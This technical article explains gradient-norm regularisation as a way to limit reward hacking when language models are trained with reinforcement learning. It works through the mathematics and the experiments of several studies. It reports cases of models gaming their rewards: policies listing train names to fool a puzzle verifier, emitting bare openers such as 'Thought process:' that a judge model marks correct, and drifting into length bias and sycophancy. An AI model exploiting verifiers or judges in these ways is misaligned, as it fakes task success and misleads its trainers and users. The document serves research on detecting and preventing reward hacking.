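# Gradient regularisation against reward hacking in reinforcement learning from human feedback and from verifiable rewards

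## Reward hacking, proxy rewards and the usual remedy

Gradient regularisation adds to a neural network's training objective a penalty on the size of the gradient, the vector that gives the direction in which a small change to the network's parameters improves its score fastest. The penalty steers training away from parameter settings where a small change greatly alters the score. Earlier work used it to help image classifiers perform well on images outside their training set. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language models to limit reward hacking, in which reinforcement learning raises a model's score while the quality of its work stalls or falls.

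### The policy and its two rewards

Reinforcement learning comes after a language model has been trained on large amounts of text and on example answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company does this for ChatGPT. The model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals rate them, and an update makes the higher-rated responses more likely and the lower-rated ones less likely. Researchers call the model being trained the *policy*. It is a probability distribution over responses, where $\pi_\phi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that a model with parameters $\phi$ answers prompt $x$ with response $y$.

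The trainers want responses that are good in some sense that matters to them, such as a correct proof or a summary that a reader would find useful. The *true reward* $R^*(x,y)$ stands for that quality. Nobody can measure it for every response in a training run, so training relies on a *proxy reward* $\tilde R(x,y)$, a score that a program can produce on demand, and maximises its average:

$$J(\phi)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\phi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\tilde R(x,y)\big].$$

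*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) spells out the premise behind training on a proxy reward, which is that if the proxy is good, raising its expected value should also raise the expected true reward. Reward hacking occurs when this premise fails during training. Suppose an automatic checker accepts 50% of a policy's answers and 10% of the accepted answers are wrong, so 45% of all answers are correct. After more training, the checker accepts 80%, but half of those are wrong, so only 40% of all answers are correct. The reward has risen from 0.5 to 0.8, but the policy has become worse. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, define hacking this way, as a rise in reward and a fall in correctness between two moments in training.

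### Three kinds of proxy, and a hack for each

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the proxy is a learned *reward model*, typically a language model adapted to output a single number. Its training data are comparisons: annotators read two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. To get from choices to scores, trainers assume the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 in which the probability of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their true rewards:

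$$P(y_1\succ y_0\mid x)=\sigma\big(R^*(x,y_1)-R^*(x,y_0)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A gap of zero gives even odds; a gap of 2 gives the better response an 88% chance. The reward model $R_\theta$, which has parameters $\theta$ of its own, learns by minimising the Bradley–Terry loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BT}}(\theta,\phi)=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(R_\theta(x,y_w)-R_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

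where the policy $\pi_\phi$ wrote both responses, $y_w$ is the one the annotator preferred and $y_l$ is the other. The loss is small when the reward model places winners well above losers. A gap of 2 in the right direction costs 0.13, no gap costs 0.69, and a gap of 2 in the wrong direction costs 2.13. The loss depends on $\phi$ as well as on $\theta$, because a reward model can be accurate on one policy's responses and poor on another's. Trainers usually collect the comparisons from the initial policy, so a low loss at that stage is weak evidence about the responses a later policy will write.

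Length bias is the most familiar weakness of reward models. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), their scores have tracked response length regardless of content since the first RLHF work on language models, and policies grow wordier as a result. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found length biases in all five reward models they tested, though several newer ones favoured shorter answers. The developers of those newer models had curated their data to remove the preference for long answers, and the models could now rank a short wrong answer above a longer correct one. A related fault appeared in ChatGPT in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It later judged that such feedback can favour agreeable answers and that the new signal had probably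 contributed to the problem, along with other changes. It began withdrawing the update three days after release.

Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces human preference with an automatic check. The simplest check is a *rule-based verifier*, a program that compares the final answer with a known solution, or runs submitted code against tests, and returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Code can pass the tests and still fail on inputs they leave out. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) report a less obvious case from logic puzzles in which a model must find a rule that separates eastbound trains from westbound ones, such as that trains with a red car go east. The verifier checked only whether an answer labelled each train in the puzzle correctly. GPT-5 and other models with RLVR training frequently skipped the rule and listed the eastbound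 trains by name, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral, which had no such training, never did. For GPT-5-mini, the number of these answers rose from 0 at low reasoning effort to 32 at medium and 84 at high. Helff and colleagues then trained two copies of one model with different verifiers. The gap between apparent and real success grew under the original verifier but stayed near zero under one that renamed the trains before checking the answer.

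When a correct answer can take many forms, trainers may prompt a second language model to act as a *judge* and use its verdict as the reward. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered a weakness in this method when one of their training runs collapsed. The policy's responses had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens (word fragments) and contained only openers such as "Solution", with no solution following, yet the judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, kept marking them correct. On one benchmark of mixed subjects, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct accepted the phrase "Thought process:" alone as a correct answer to 67% of questions, compared with 29% for GPT-4o and less than 1% for Claude 4.

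### How rewards change the policy

All of these scores act on the policy through the *policy gradient*, the vector of derivatives of $J$ with respect to the parameters:

$$\nabla_\phi J(\phi)=\mathbb{E}\big[\big(\tilde R(x,y)-b(x)\big)\,\nabla_\phi\log\pi_\phi(y\mid x)\big].$$

The factor $\nabla_\phi\log\pi_\phi(y\mid x)$ is the direction in parameter space that makes response $y$ more likely. The bracket, known as the *advantage*, scales the step along that direction, so that responses scoring above the baseline $b(x)$ become more likely and those scoring below it become less likely. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), now the standard method for training models to reason, samples a group of responses to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline. The original GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Liu, Chen and colleagues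 (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, objected that this division gives extra weight to very easy or very hard questions, and their variant, Dr. GRPO, omits it. Ackermann and colleagues train with Dr. GRPO, so the arithmetic below omits it too.

Take one prompt and four responses with rewards 1, 1, 0, 0. The baseline is 0.5, so each accepted response has an advantage of $+0.5$ and each rejected one $-0.5$. With $g_i$ for the direction that makes response $i$ more likely, the prompt contributes

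$$\tfrac14\big(0.5\,g_1+0.5\,g_2-0.5\,g_3-0.5\,g_4\big)=\tfrac14\Big(\frac{g_1+g_2}{2}-\frac{g_3+g_4}{2}\Big).$$

The update points from the average rejected response towards the average accepted one, with a weight of 1/4. If the rewards are 1, 1, 1, 0, the weight drops to 3/16. If all four rewards are 1, the baseline is also 1, so every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes no gradient. Four zeros also give no gradient.

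Bay and Yearick (2026) prove the general pattern in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. When the verifier accepts $k$ of $G$ responses, the weight is $k(G-k)/G^2$, which is the variance of the group's rewards and is greatest for an even split. The weight is zero for unanimous groups, in which the verifier accepts all the responses or none. Bay and Yearick put the share of unanimous groups at 44% for Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems, when each group has eight responses. The training system in *DAPO* (2025) discards such groups and samples further prompts until the batch is full.

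When all the responses in a group get the same reward, the group adds nothing to the estimated gradient, whether its answers are right or wrong. If the verifier accepts four wrong responses out of four, that prompt does nothing to move the policy away from them. The *gradient norm*, the length of the vector $\nabla_\phi J$, measures how fast the proxy reward would change if the parameters moved. It would take a separate argument to show that the norm also indicates how wrong the proxy is.

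### The KL penalty

The usual defence against reward hacking leaves the proxy as it is and restrains the policy. Trainers keep a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, the *reference model* $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\phi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\tilde R(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\phi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

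The second term is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages $\log\big(\pi_\phi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as the policy shifts probability onto responses that are rare under the reference model. The coefficient $\beta$ scales the penalty. At $\beta=0.05$, a response that is ten times as likely under the policy as under the reference model has about 0.12 subtracted from its reward.

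The penalty is used because reward models are trained on responses from the initial model, or one close to it, and score responses of that kind most reliably. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that hacking worsens as the policy drifts away from those data. The penalty limits this drift. A rule-based verifier has no training data to drift from, so it does not lose accuracy as the policy changes. Liu and colleagues conclude that it removes the need for the penalty, and they set $\beta$ to zero. The developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3, two large language models of 2025, also dropped the penalty. However, a fixed rule can have gaps from the start, and training can lead the policy to exploit them. The train puzzles are an example, and Helff and colleagues produced the effect with Olmo 3's own training pipeline. Where trainers do keep the penalty,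 it discourages every departure from the reference model, including improvements.

### Sharp and flat optima

Ackermann and colleagues propose penalising the steepness of the reward instead of the policy's distance from its starting point. If each setting of the policy's parameters is a point on the ground and the average proxy reward, $J$, is the height at that point, training moves the policy uphill. Around a *flat* optimum, the parameters can move some way in any direction with little loss of $J$. Around a *sharp* optimum, which may be slightly higher, even a small move can lower $J$ a lot. The gradient is zero at the exact top of both, but the slopes leading up to a sharp optimum are steeper, so a penalty on steepness makes it harder for training to reach.

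If true quality varies gradually between similar answers, any abrupt peak, or needle, in the proxy reward is an error in the proxy. Suppose a judge gives full marks to a wrong answer in one peculiar format and low marks to the same answer in a slightly different format. The answer's quality has hardly changed, so at least one of the scores must be badly wrong. This argument is about neighbouring *responses*, whereas the landscape above is one of neighbouring *parameters*, and extending the argument to parameters requires further assumptions.

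Ideally, trainers would maximise the proxy reward minus some multiple of the Bradley–Terry loss on the current policy's responses, so that the policy scores highly only where the scores are accurate. But computing that loss requires new comparisons for each version of the policy. Gradient regularisation instead penalises the squared gradient norm, which trainers can estimate with one extra gradient calculation at slightly shifted parameters. This penalty lets the policy move any distance from its starting point, as long as the gradient norm stays small along the way.

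Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that the substitution could fail if a proxy has regions that are flat and wrong, because the penalty would then favour them. Moya and colleagues prove that no regulariser using only the policy and the verifier can guarantee fewer accepted errors without a loss of correct answers. The method could still work on most of the proxies people use, and finding out whether it does will take experiments as well as proofs. When does training towards flat optima keep the proxy reward accurate, and does it prevent more reward hacking than a KL penalty that holds the policy near its starting point?

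## How the gradient norm is penalised during training

Gradient regularisation replaces the average proxy reward $J(\phi)$ with a penalised objective,

$$F(\phi)=J(\phi)-\gamma\,\|\nabla J(\phi)\|^2,$$

where $\gamma>0$ sets the strength of the penalty. To climb $F$, an optimiser needs its gradient. Write $g=\nabla J(\phi)$ for the policy gradient and $H$ for the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives of $J$. The squared norm is the sum $\sum_j g_j^2$, and its derivative with respect to parameter $\phi_i$ is $2\sum_j H_{ij}g_j$. Hence

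$$\nabla F=g-2\gamma Hg.$$

The product $Hg$ is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move uphill along $g$. Low on a peak, the slope gets steeper on the way up, so $Hg$ points roughly the same way as $g$ and the penalty, which subtracts $Hg$, slows the climb. Near the summit the slope flattens, so $Hg$ points roughly the opposite way and subtracting it speeds up the climb.

### Two gradients in place of a Hessian

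For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, $H$ has about $2\times10^{18}$ entries, far too many to compute or store. The update needs only the product $Hg$, however, and a Taylor expansion supplies it. For a small displacement $v$,

$$\nabla J(\phi+v)=g+Hv+O(\|v\|^2).$$

Take $v=-\varepsilon g$, a short step towards lower reward, and write $g_{\mathrm{low}}$ for the gradient at the point it reaches. Then

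$$g_{\mathrm{low}}=\nabla J(\phi-\varepsilon g)\approx g-\varepsilon Hg,\qquad\text{so}\qquad Hg\approx\frac{g-g_{\mathrm{low}}}{\varepsilon}.$$

Putting this into $\nabla F$ leaves only ordinary gradients:

$$\nabla F\approx g+\frac{2\gamma}{\varepsilon}\,(g_{\mathrm{low}}-g).$$

The step size $\varepsilon$ must be neither too large nor too small. Zhao, Zhang and Hu (2022), in *Penalizing Gradient Norm for Efficiently Improving Generalization in Deep Learning*, explain that a large step makes the neglected terms too large to ignore, while a very small one makes the two gradients so similar that their difference loses precision.

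Ackermann and colleagues' equations and code differ by factors of two. The table gives the multiple of $Hg$ that each version subtracts from $g$.

| Version | Multiple of $Hg$ |
|---|---|
| Objective, $J-\gamma\|\nabla J\|^2$ | $2\gamma$ |
| Update rule in the paper's text | $\gamma/2$ |
| Pseudocode in the paper's appendix | $\gamma$ |

The finite difference is half the gradient of $\|\nabla J\|^2$, but the printed update rule treats it as the whole gradient and multiplies it by $\gamma/2$. The finite-difference method comes from *Understanding Gradient Regularization in Deep Learning* (Karakida, Takase and colleagues, 2022), which defines the penalty for a loss $\mathcal L$ as $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\|\nabla\mathcal L\|^2$. The gradient of that penalty is exactly $\gamma H\nabla\mathcal L$, where $H$ is the Hessian of $\mathcal L$, and this matches the pseudocode. Setting $\gamma=0.001$ in the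 code therefore gives the squared gradient norm a weight of 0.0005 in the objective. An implementation based on the printed update rule would apply half the code's penalty at the same $\gamma$.

### One update, step by step

The code minimises a loss equal to the negative of the reward, so a step that increases the loss decreases the reward. In terms of reward, a single update works as follows.

1. The policy writes eight responses to each prompt, and the reward model or verifier scores them.
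2. The program computes $g$ over the whole batch and, if its length exceeds 10, shortens it to 10.
3. It saves the parameters and moves to $\phi-\varepsilon g$, with $\varepsilon=0.001$. Only the transformer blocks move, which are the stacked layers between the input embedding and the output layer.
4. At the shifted parameters it computes $g_{\mathrm{low}}$ from the same responses and the same rewards, again with a maximum length of 10.
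5. It combines the two gradients into $d=g+\frac{\gamma}{\varepsilon}(g_{\mathrm{low}}-g)$.
6. It restores the saved parameters, limits the length of $d$ to 1 and hands it to the optimiser Adam, which makes the actual update.

Training uses the shifted parameters only to measure a gradient, and the policy never generates responses with them. Training then restores the original parameters, applies Adam's step to them, and starts the next update from the result.

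The length limits, known as gradient clipping, stop occasional spikes from destabilising training, but they also alter the penalty where the reward is steepest. If both gradients are longer than 10, clipping makes them the same length, so the difference between them reflects only a change in direction, not in steepness.

### Two peaks

An invented example, taken from none of these papers, shows what the penalty does to a sharp optimum. Suppose the policy has a single parameter and the proxy reward has two Gaussian peaks far apart. One is sharp, with height 1.0 and width 0.1, and the other is flat, with height 0.9 and width 1. At distance $u$ from a summit of height $h$ and width $w$, the reward is

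$$J=h\,e^{-u^2/2w^2}.$$

The slope is steepest at $u=w$, where it equals $0.607\,h/w$, or 6.07 on the sharp peak and 0.55 on the flat one. With $\gamma=0.1$ in the objective, the penalties at those points are about 3.7 and 0.03. No reward in this landscape exceeds 1, so the penalty of 3.7 pushes the objective far below zero on the flank of the sharp peak, while the flat peak hardly changes.

In one dimension, the gradient of the penalised objective is $J'(1-2\gamma J'')$, which reverses direction wherever $J''$ exceeds $1/(2\gamma)=5$. On the sharp peak, this happens between 0.10 and 0.32 from the summit, so a policy that approaches from further out stops at 0.32, where the reward is only 0.005. On the flat peak, $J''$ never exceeds 0.40, so a policy can reach the summit.

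The finite-difference estimate reproduces the reversal. At a distance of 0.2 from the sharp summit, the slope is 2.707. With $\varepsilon=0.001$, the program steps 0.0027 further from the summit, where the slope is 2.598. Dividing the difference of $-0.109$ by $\varepsilon$ gives an estimate of $-108.9$, compared with an exact value of $-109.9$. Multiplying the estimate by $2\gamma=0.2$ and adding 2.7 gives about $-19$, a strong push away from the summit.

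The slope is zero at both summits, so the penalty is zero there too, and the penalised objective is still 1.0 on the sharp summit and 0.9 on the flat one. The penalty makes the sharp summit harder to reach, but a policy that starts within 0.10 of it will still climb to the top. Barrett and Dherin (2020) similarly note in *Implicit Gradient Regularization* that every local minimum of the original loss is also a local minimum of the penalised one, so the penalty does not by itself help training escape these minima.

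With finite steps, however, the penalty can drive training away from a sharp summit. Near a summit, each step of plain gradient ascent with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the displacement from the summit by $1-\eta\kappa$, where $\kappa$ is the size of the second derivative there. If $\eta\kappa>2$, each step overshoots the summit and lands further away than it started. On the sharp summit, the penalty raises $\kappa$ from 100 to $100+2\gamma\times100^2=2{,}100$. At $\eta=0.005$, each unpenalised step halves the distance to this summit, while each penalised step lands on the other side, 9.5 times further away. On the flat summit, the penalty raises $\kappa$ only from 0.90 to 1.06, so training converges with or without it.

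At any learning rate between about 0.00095 and 0.02, plain ascent could settle on the sharp summit but penalised ascent would be thrown off it. These thresholds apply to plain gradient steps and do not carry over directly to language-model training, where Adam rescales each step and clipping limits its size.

### From image classifiers to policies

Barrett and Dherin came to the penalty by studying gradient descent without one. Imagine a ball rolling down a loss surface $E$ and adjusting its direction continuously. Gradient descent instead takes straight steps of size $h$, each in the direction that was steepest at its start, and so it drifts off the ball's path. To leading order, the steps follow the continuous path of a different loss,

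$$\tilde E=E+\frac h4\|\nabla E\|^2.$$

Ordinary training already contains a weak gradient penalty, which grows with the learning rate. Detecting this penalty requires comparing a training step with a continuous path. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) points out that comparing a full-batch step with the straight displacement $-h\nabla E$ would show no effect, because the two are identical.

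Barrett and Dherin illustrate the effect with a model that predicts $y$ as $abx$, where $a$ and $b$ are its parameters. Every pair with $ab=y/x$ fits a single data point perfectly, so the optima form a curve, and the penalty is zero along it. Away from the curve, the squared gradient is proportional to $(a^2+b^2)E$, where $E$ is the loss. If $y/x=1$, the loss is therefore much flatter around $a=b=1$ than around $a=10$, $b=0.1$. Larger learning rates led training to the flatter part of the curve, because the penalty changed the path of training and therefore which of the many equally good optima it reached.

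They also added the penalty explicitly, as $E+\mu\|\nabla E\|^2$, and found that it raised the test accuracy of an image classifier. An explicit term can be far stronger than the implicit one. Ackermann and colleagues use a learning rate of $5\times10^{-6}$, at which the implicit weight $h/4$ would be about $1.3\times10^{-6}$, roughly 400 times smaller than the explicit weight of 0.0005 in their mathematics runs. This comparison holds only for plain gradient descent. *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023) extends the analysis to Adam, which needs a separate derivation.

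A separate line of work led to almost the same algorithm. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2020) introduced the method now called SAM, which trains a network to have a low loss everywhere within a distance $\rho$ of its parameters. For a policy, this means maximising the lowest reward in that neighbourhood:

$$\max_\phi\;\min_{\|\delta\|\le\rho}J(\phi+\delta).$$

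Finding the true minimum takes too much computation, so SAM steps a distance $\rho$ straight downhill, takes the gradient $g_{\mathrm{low}}$ there and applies it to the original parameters. Setting $\gamma=\varepsilon$ in step 5 of the algorithm also trains on $g_{\mathrm{low}}$ alone, because $d=g+(g_{\mathrm{low}}-g)=g_{\mathrm{low}}$. Karakida and colleagues point out this equivalence for a single update. Ackermann and colleagues set both $\gamma$ and $\varepsilon$ to 0.001 in their mathematics runs, so those runs amount to SAM, except that the length of the downhill step varies with the gradient instead of staying at $\rho$. In their tests with learned reward models they tuned $\gamma$, and the best value for a 1.5-billion-parameter model was 0.03. That setting gives $d=30\,g_{\mathrm{low}}-29\,g$, which extrapolates far beyond SAM.

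SAM's fixed step length matters at a summit, where the gradient is zero. With $\rho=0.1$, its worst-case objective is 0.61 at the sharp summit and 0.90 at the flat one, so it ranks the flat peak higher. The squared-gradient penalty still ranks the sharp peak higher, because its downhill step shrinks to zero with the gradient.

Zhao, Zhang and Hu penalise the norm itself rather than its square, which gives a fixed step length $r$ and the combination $(1-\alpha)g+\alpha g_{\mathrm{low}}$, where $\alpha$ is the penalty's strength divided by $r$. SAM is the case $\alpha=1$, and tuning $\alpha$ gave better results. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, a WideResNet-28-10 convolutional network had a test error of 18.99% with standard training, 16.53% with SAM and 16.02% with a tuned $\alpha$, so SAM alone achieved most of the gain.

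Karakida and colleagues compared ways of computing the penalty's gradient. Stepping towards higher loss gave better test accuracy than stepping towards lower loss or differentiating the gradient norm exactly, and relatively large steps, with $\varepsilon$ around 0.1, worked best. They attribute this to the finite difference averaging the Hessian along the whole step instead of evaluating it at one point. For a simple, analytically solvable network, they also proved that, within the range of small steps, larger uphill steps strengthen a bias towards sparse solutions. Training a policy with $\varepsilon=0.001$ uses steps a hundredth as large for the same gradient, so it is unclear how much of this advantage carries over.

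### When the penalty does harm

Adam divides each parameter's step by a running average of the size of its recent gradients. Trainers often combine it with *warm-up*, a period at the start of training in which the learning rate rises gradually from near zero. Zhao, Zhang and Hu (2024) found in *When Will Gradient Regularization Be Harmful?* that gradient regularisation can interact badly with Adam and warm-up used together. They trained image-classifying transformers from scratch, with five random seeds per setting. Their largest model, ViT-B, had the following test errors on the ten-class dataset CIFAR-10.

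| Training with Adam | No penalty | Penalty throughout | Penalty after warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without warm-up | 18.72% | 16.11% | – |
| With warm-up | 10.83% | 12.36% | 9.42% |

The penalty improved performance without warm-up but reduced it when the two were combined. This harm was greater in larger models, and the smallest model still improved on CIFAR-10. Zhao and colleagues attribute the harm to the first stage of training, when the penalty makes gradients shrink faster and Adam's running averages become unreliable. They support this with a theorem showing that, for independent Gaussian gradients whose spread decays exponentially, faster decay makes the adaptive learning rate vary more in nearly all cases. They propose applying the penalty only after warm-up.

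Ackermann and colleagues also use Adam, and their pseudocode applies the penalty at every update. A policy starts from trained parameters instead of random ones, so its early gradients may behave differently from those of a new image classifier. Still, delaying the penalty is easy to try in a run that combines it with warm-up.

### Noise in the batch gradient

So far $g$ has been the exact gradient of $J$. In practice the program has only an estimate $\hat g$ from a finite batch of responses, and the expected squared length of the estimate is larger:

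$$\mathbb E\,\|\hat g\|^2=\|g\|^2+\mathbb E\,\|\hat g-g\|^2.$$

The extra term is the sampling variance. If half of all batches give a gradient of $+2$ and half give $-2$, the true gradient is zero but the average squared gradient is 4.

Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021) show in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* that training on small batches implicitly penalises both regions where the full gradient is large and regions where the batches' gradients disagree. As a result, a global minimum of the original loss may not be even a local minimum of the penalised one. The penalty is therefore guaranteed to vanish at every maximum of the objective only when the gradients are exact. A penalty computed from noisy gradients can push training away from a maximum if the gradients from individual responses still differ there.

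For a policy, the disagreement comes largely from differences in reward between responses to the same prompt. Groups whose responses all get the same reward therefore add neither gradient nor variance, and evenly split groups add the most. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) proves a related result for the exact gradient: a prompt's expected gradient is close to zero whenever its rewards have a small standard deviation, whatever the average reward.

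Penalising the batch gradient therefore favours policies whose responses all get the same score. The reward term is still higher when every response is accepted than when every response is rejected. But neither the penalty nor the reward term discourages an exploit that works every time. Larger batches reduce the variance term but don't discourage such an exploit either.

### Reused responses and other design choices

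In step 4 the program computes $g_{\mathrm{low}}$ from responses that the unshifted policy wrote. Strictly, the gradient at the shifted parameters calls for responses from the shifted policy, or for *importance weights*, which multiply each old response's contribution by the ratio of its probabilities under the two policies. Ackermann and colleagues skip both to save computation and acknowledge that this introduces a bias. The form of the bias follows from differentiating the policy gradient once more. With $A$ for the advantage,

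$$H=\mathbb E\big[A\,\nabla^2\log\pi_\phi\big]+\mathbb E\big[A\,\nabla\log\pi_\phi\,(\nabla\log\pi_\phi)^{\!\top}\big].$$

The term on the right arises because changing the parameters changes which responses the policy generates. Reusing the old responses without reweighting them omits this term.

The program can omit the derivative of $\|\nabla J\|^2$ entirely, as it does for a policy that gives each complete response a separate adjustable score and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so the gradient on a fixed set of responses is the same at every parameter setting. This makes $g_{\mathrm{low}}=g$, so the penalty has no effect. A language model computes its scores through many nonlinear layers, so the two gradients differ. But the program still subtracts only part of the derivative, while the theoretical argument connecting flat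 optima with accurate rewards concerns the whole norm.

To justify the shortcut, Ackermann and colleagues measured the importance weights at $\varepsilon=0.001$. The weights averaged about 1.0, with a standard deviation of about 0.25 and a range of roughly 0.6 to 1.4, which suggests that the two policies are close. This does not fully justify the shortcut, because the algorithm uses the difference between two gradients, and as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the omitted part of that difference shrinks no faster than the part that remains.

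They also tested the alternatives directly, using Pythia 1B, a small open language model, as the policy and training it to summarise Reddit posts. The table shows how often a gold reward model, a stronger model used in place of human judgement, scored the policy's summaries higher than reference summaries. Each entry comes from a single training run.

| Variant | $\gamma=0.0003$ | $\gamma=0.001$ | $\gamma=0.003$ | $\gamma=0.01$ |
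|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard method | 48.7% | 58.4% | 55.5% | 47.6% |
| Importance weights | 52.2% | 49.4% | 54.6% | 42.9% |
| Fresh responses from the shifted policy | 53.0% | 49.3% | 48.5% | 39.3% |
| All parameters shifted | 48.9% | 49.1% | 53.6% | 47.0% |

The more faithful estimates did worse at three of the four strengths. For fresh responses, Ackermann and colleagues attribute this to extra variance, and the arithmetic of step 5 supports their explanation. With $\varepsilon=0.001$ and $\gamma=0.01$, the combined gradient is $10\,g_{\mathrm{low}}-9\,g$. If the two gradients come from independent batches, their errors do not cancel, and the combination is about 13 times as noisy as a single gradient. At $\gamma=0.0003$, the combination is $0.3\,g_{\mathrm{low}}+0.7\,g$, an average of two independent estimates, which is less noisy than either. Fresh responses scored best of all the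 variants at this weakest setting, and their scores fell steadily as the strength increased. When both gradients come from the same responses, they share most of their error, which cancels in the difference.

Noise explains the importance-weighted runs less well. Those runs reuse the same responses and restore the missing term, except that they keep each weight between 0.5 and 1.5. If the benefit came from penalising the true gradient norm, they should have done at least as well as the standard method. But their scores go from 52.2% to 49.4% to 54.6% as the penalty strengthens. This erratic pattern suggests that chance alone can move a run by several points. It would take several seeds per setting to tell whether the bias is harmless, or even helpful.

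The last row of the table concerns shifting only the transformer blocks, which in effect penalises only their share of the gradient norm. At $\gamma=0.001$ this scored 58.4%, against 49.1% for shifting every parameter. The gap narrows to 4.8 points if each variant uses its best $\gamma$. Ackermann and colleagues suspect that shifting the embedding layer has an outsized effect on the model and destabilises training. *Layer-wise Adaptive Gradient Norm Penalizing Method for Efficient and Accurate Deep Learning* (2025) also restricts the penalty to a few chosen layers, but does so to avoid most of the added computation.

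After initial experiments, Ackermann and colleagues kept $\varepsilon$ at 0.001 for every task. They carried $\gamma=0.001$ over to the mathematics runs without tuning, but with learned reward models they had to tune both $\gamma$ and the coefficient of the KL penalty. They found that gradient regularisation worked best at a learning rate of $5\times10^{-6}$, compared with $3\times10^{-6}$ for the other methods.

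### Cost per update

Karakida and colleagues estimate how much computation the penalty requires by counting matrix multiplications in a fully connected network of $L$ layers. An ordinary gradient takes about $3L$, the finite-difference method $6L$, and differentiating the gradient norm exactly $9L$. The exact method also needs more memory, because it must store the intermediate results of the first gradient calculation.

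In Ackermann and colleagues' runs on MATH, a set of competition problems, the policy update took 60 milliseconds without the penalty and 150 with it, on eight GH200 processors. Saving and restoring the parameters may account for part of the increase beyond a doubling. Generating the responses took 7.4 seconds, so the penalty lengthened generation and update together by about 1%. Generating fresh responses from the shifted policy would have nearly doubled the total.

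## The theoretical case that flat optima mean accurate rewards

Ackermann and colleagues link the gradient norm to the accuracy of the proxy reward in three steps. First, penalising the gradient norm leads training to flat maxima. Second, around a flat maximum, the policy rarely produces two similar responses with very different proxy rewards. Third, if similar responses always have similar true rewards, every such pair is an error in the proxy reward and adds to its Bradley–Terry loss. The proofs rest on assumptions that suit a robot's movements better than text.

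### Flatness around a parameter setting

The link between the gradient and flatness comes from the mean value theorem. For any two parameter settings $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$, there is a point $\zeta$ on the line between them where

$$J(\phi_1)-J(\phi_2)=\nabla J(\zeta)\cdot(\phi_1-\phi_2).$$

The difference in reward is therefore at most the gradient norm at $\zeta$ times the distance between the settings. If the gradient norm stays below $c$ throughout a ball of radius $\mathcal E$, moving from the centre to any other point in the ball can lower the reward by at most $c\,\mathcal E$.

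Ackermann and colleagues define flatness in these terms. A maximum $\phi^*$ is flat, with radius $\mathcal E$ and drop $\Delta$, if

$$J(\phi^*)-J(\phi^*+v)\le\Delta\qquad\text{for every }v\text{ with }\|v\|\le\mathcal E.$$

This requires the gradient to be small across the whole ball. A zero gradient at the summit is not enough, as the sharp peak in the previous section shows.

### From parameters to responses

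The next step needs a policy whose responses are points in a continuous space. Ackermann and colleagues assume a *Gaussian policy*, which answers prompt $x$ with $y=\mu_\phi(x)+Z$, where $\mu_\phi(x)$ is the mean response and $Z$ is normally distributed noise. Training changes the mean but not the spread of the noise. A robot controller can work this way, with $\mu_\phi(x)$ as the mean forces applied at the joints.

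Changing the parameters of such a policy has the same effect as adding a fixed shift to every response. Let $B$ be the *Jacobian* of the mean response, the matrix of its derivatives with respect to the parameters. A small parameter change $v$ shifts each response by about $Bv$, so if the reward changes little under $v$, it also changes little under that shift.

Lee and Yoon (2025) introduced this idea in *Flat Reward in Policy Parameter Space Implies Robust Reinforcement Learning*. They considered maxima around which the expected reward is exactly constant and argued that it must also stay constant under small disturbances to the actions. Ackermann and colleagues relaxed "constant" to "falls by at most $\Delta$".

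Lee and Yoon tested the idea on simulated walking and running robots, with five random seeds per setting. They compared PPO, a standard policy-gradient method, with a version that used SAM. On the running robot HalfCheetah, SAM reduced the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, a common measure of sharpness, from about 15,193 to 276. When they added noise to the actions, the ordinary policy's reward fell by 69%, from 4,758 to 1,469, while the SAM policy's fell by 24%, from 6,523 to 4,949. On a two-legged walker, the ordinary policy's reward fell by 88% and the SAM policy's by 60%.

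They also added random noise to the rewards during training. On HalfCheetah, this reduced reward by 23% with ordinary PPO and by 8% with SAM. The noise averaged zero, so it did not consistently favour any wrong behaviour, whereas a reward model that always overrates long answers does. Tolerance of random noise is therefore little evidence of resistance to that kind of error.

Ackermann and colleagues express robustness to shifts in terms of pairs of responses. Two responses to the same prompt form a *sharp pair* if they are within distance $\delta$ of each other but their proxy rewards differ by more than $K$. Let $P_{\text{sharp}}$ be the probability that two independent responses from the policy form a sharp pair. The policy is $(\delta,K,\rho)$-pairwise robust if $P_{\text{sharp}}\le\rho$.

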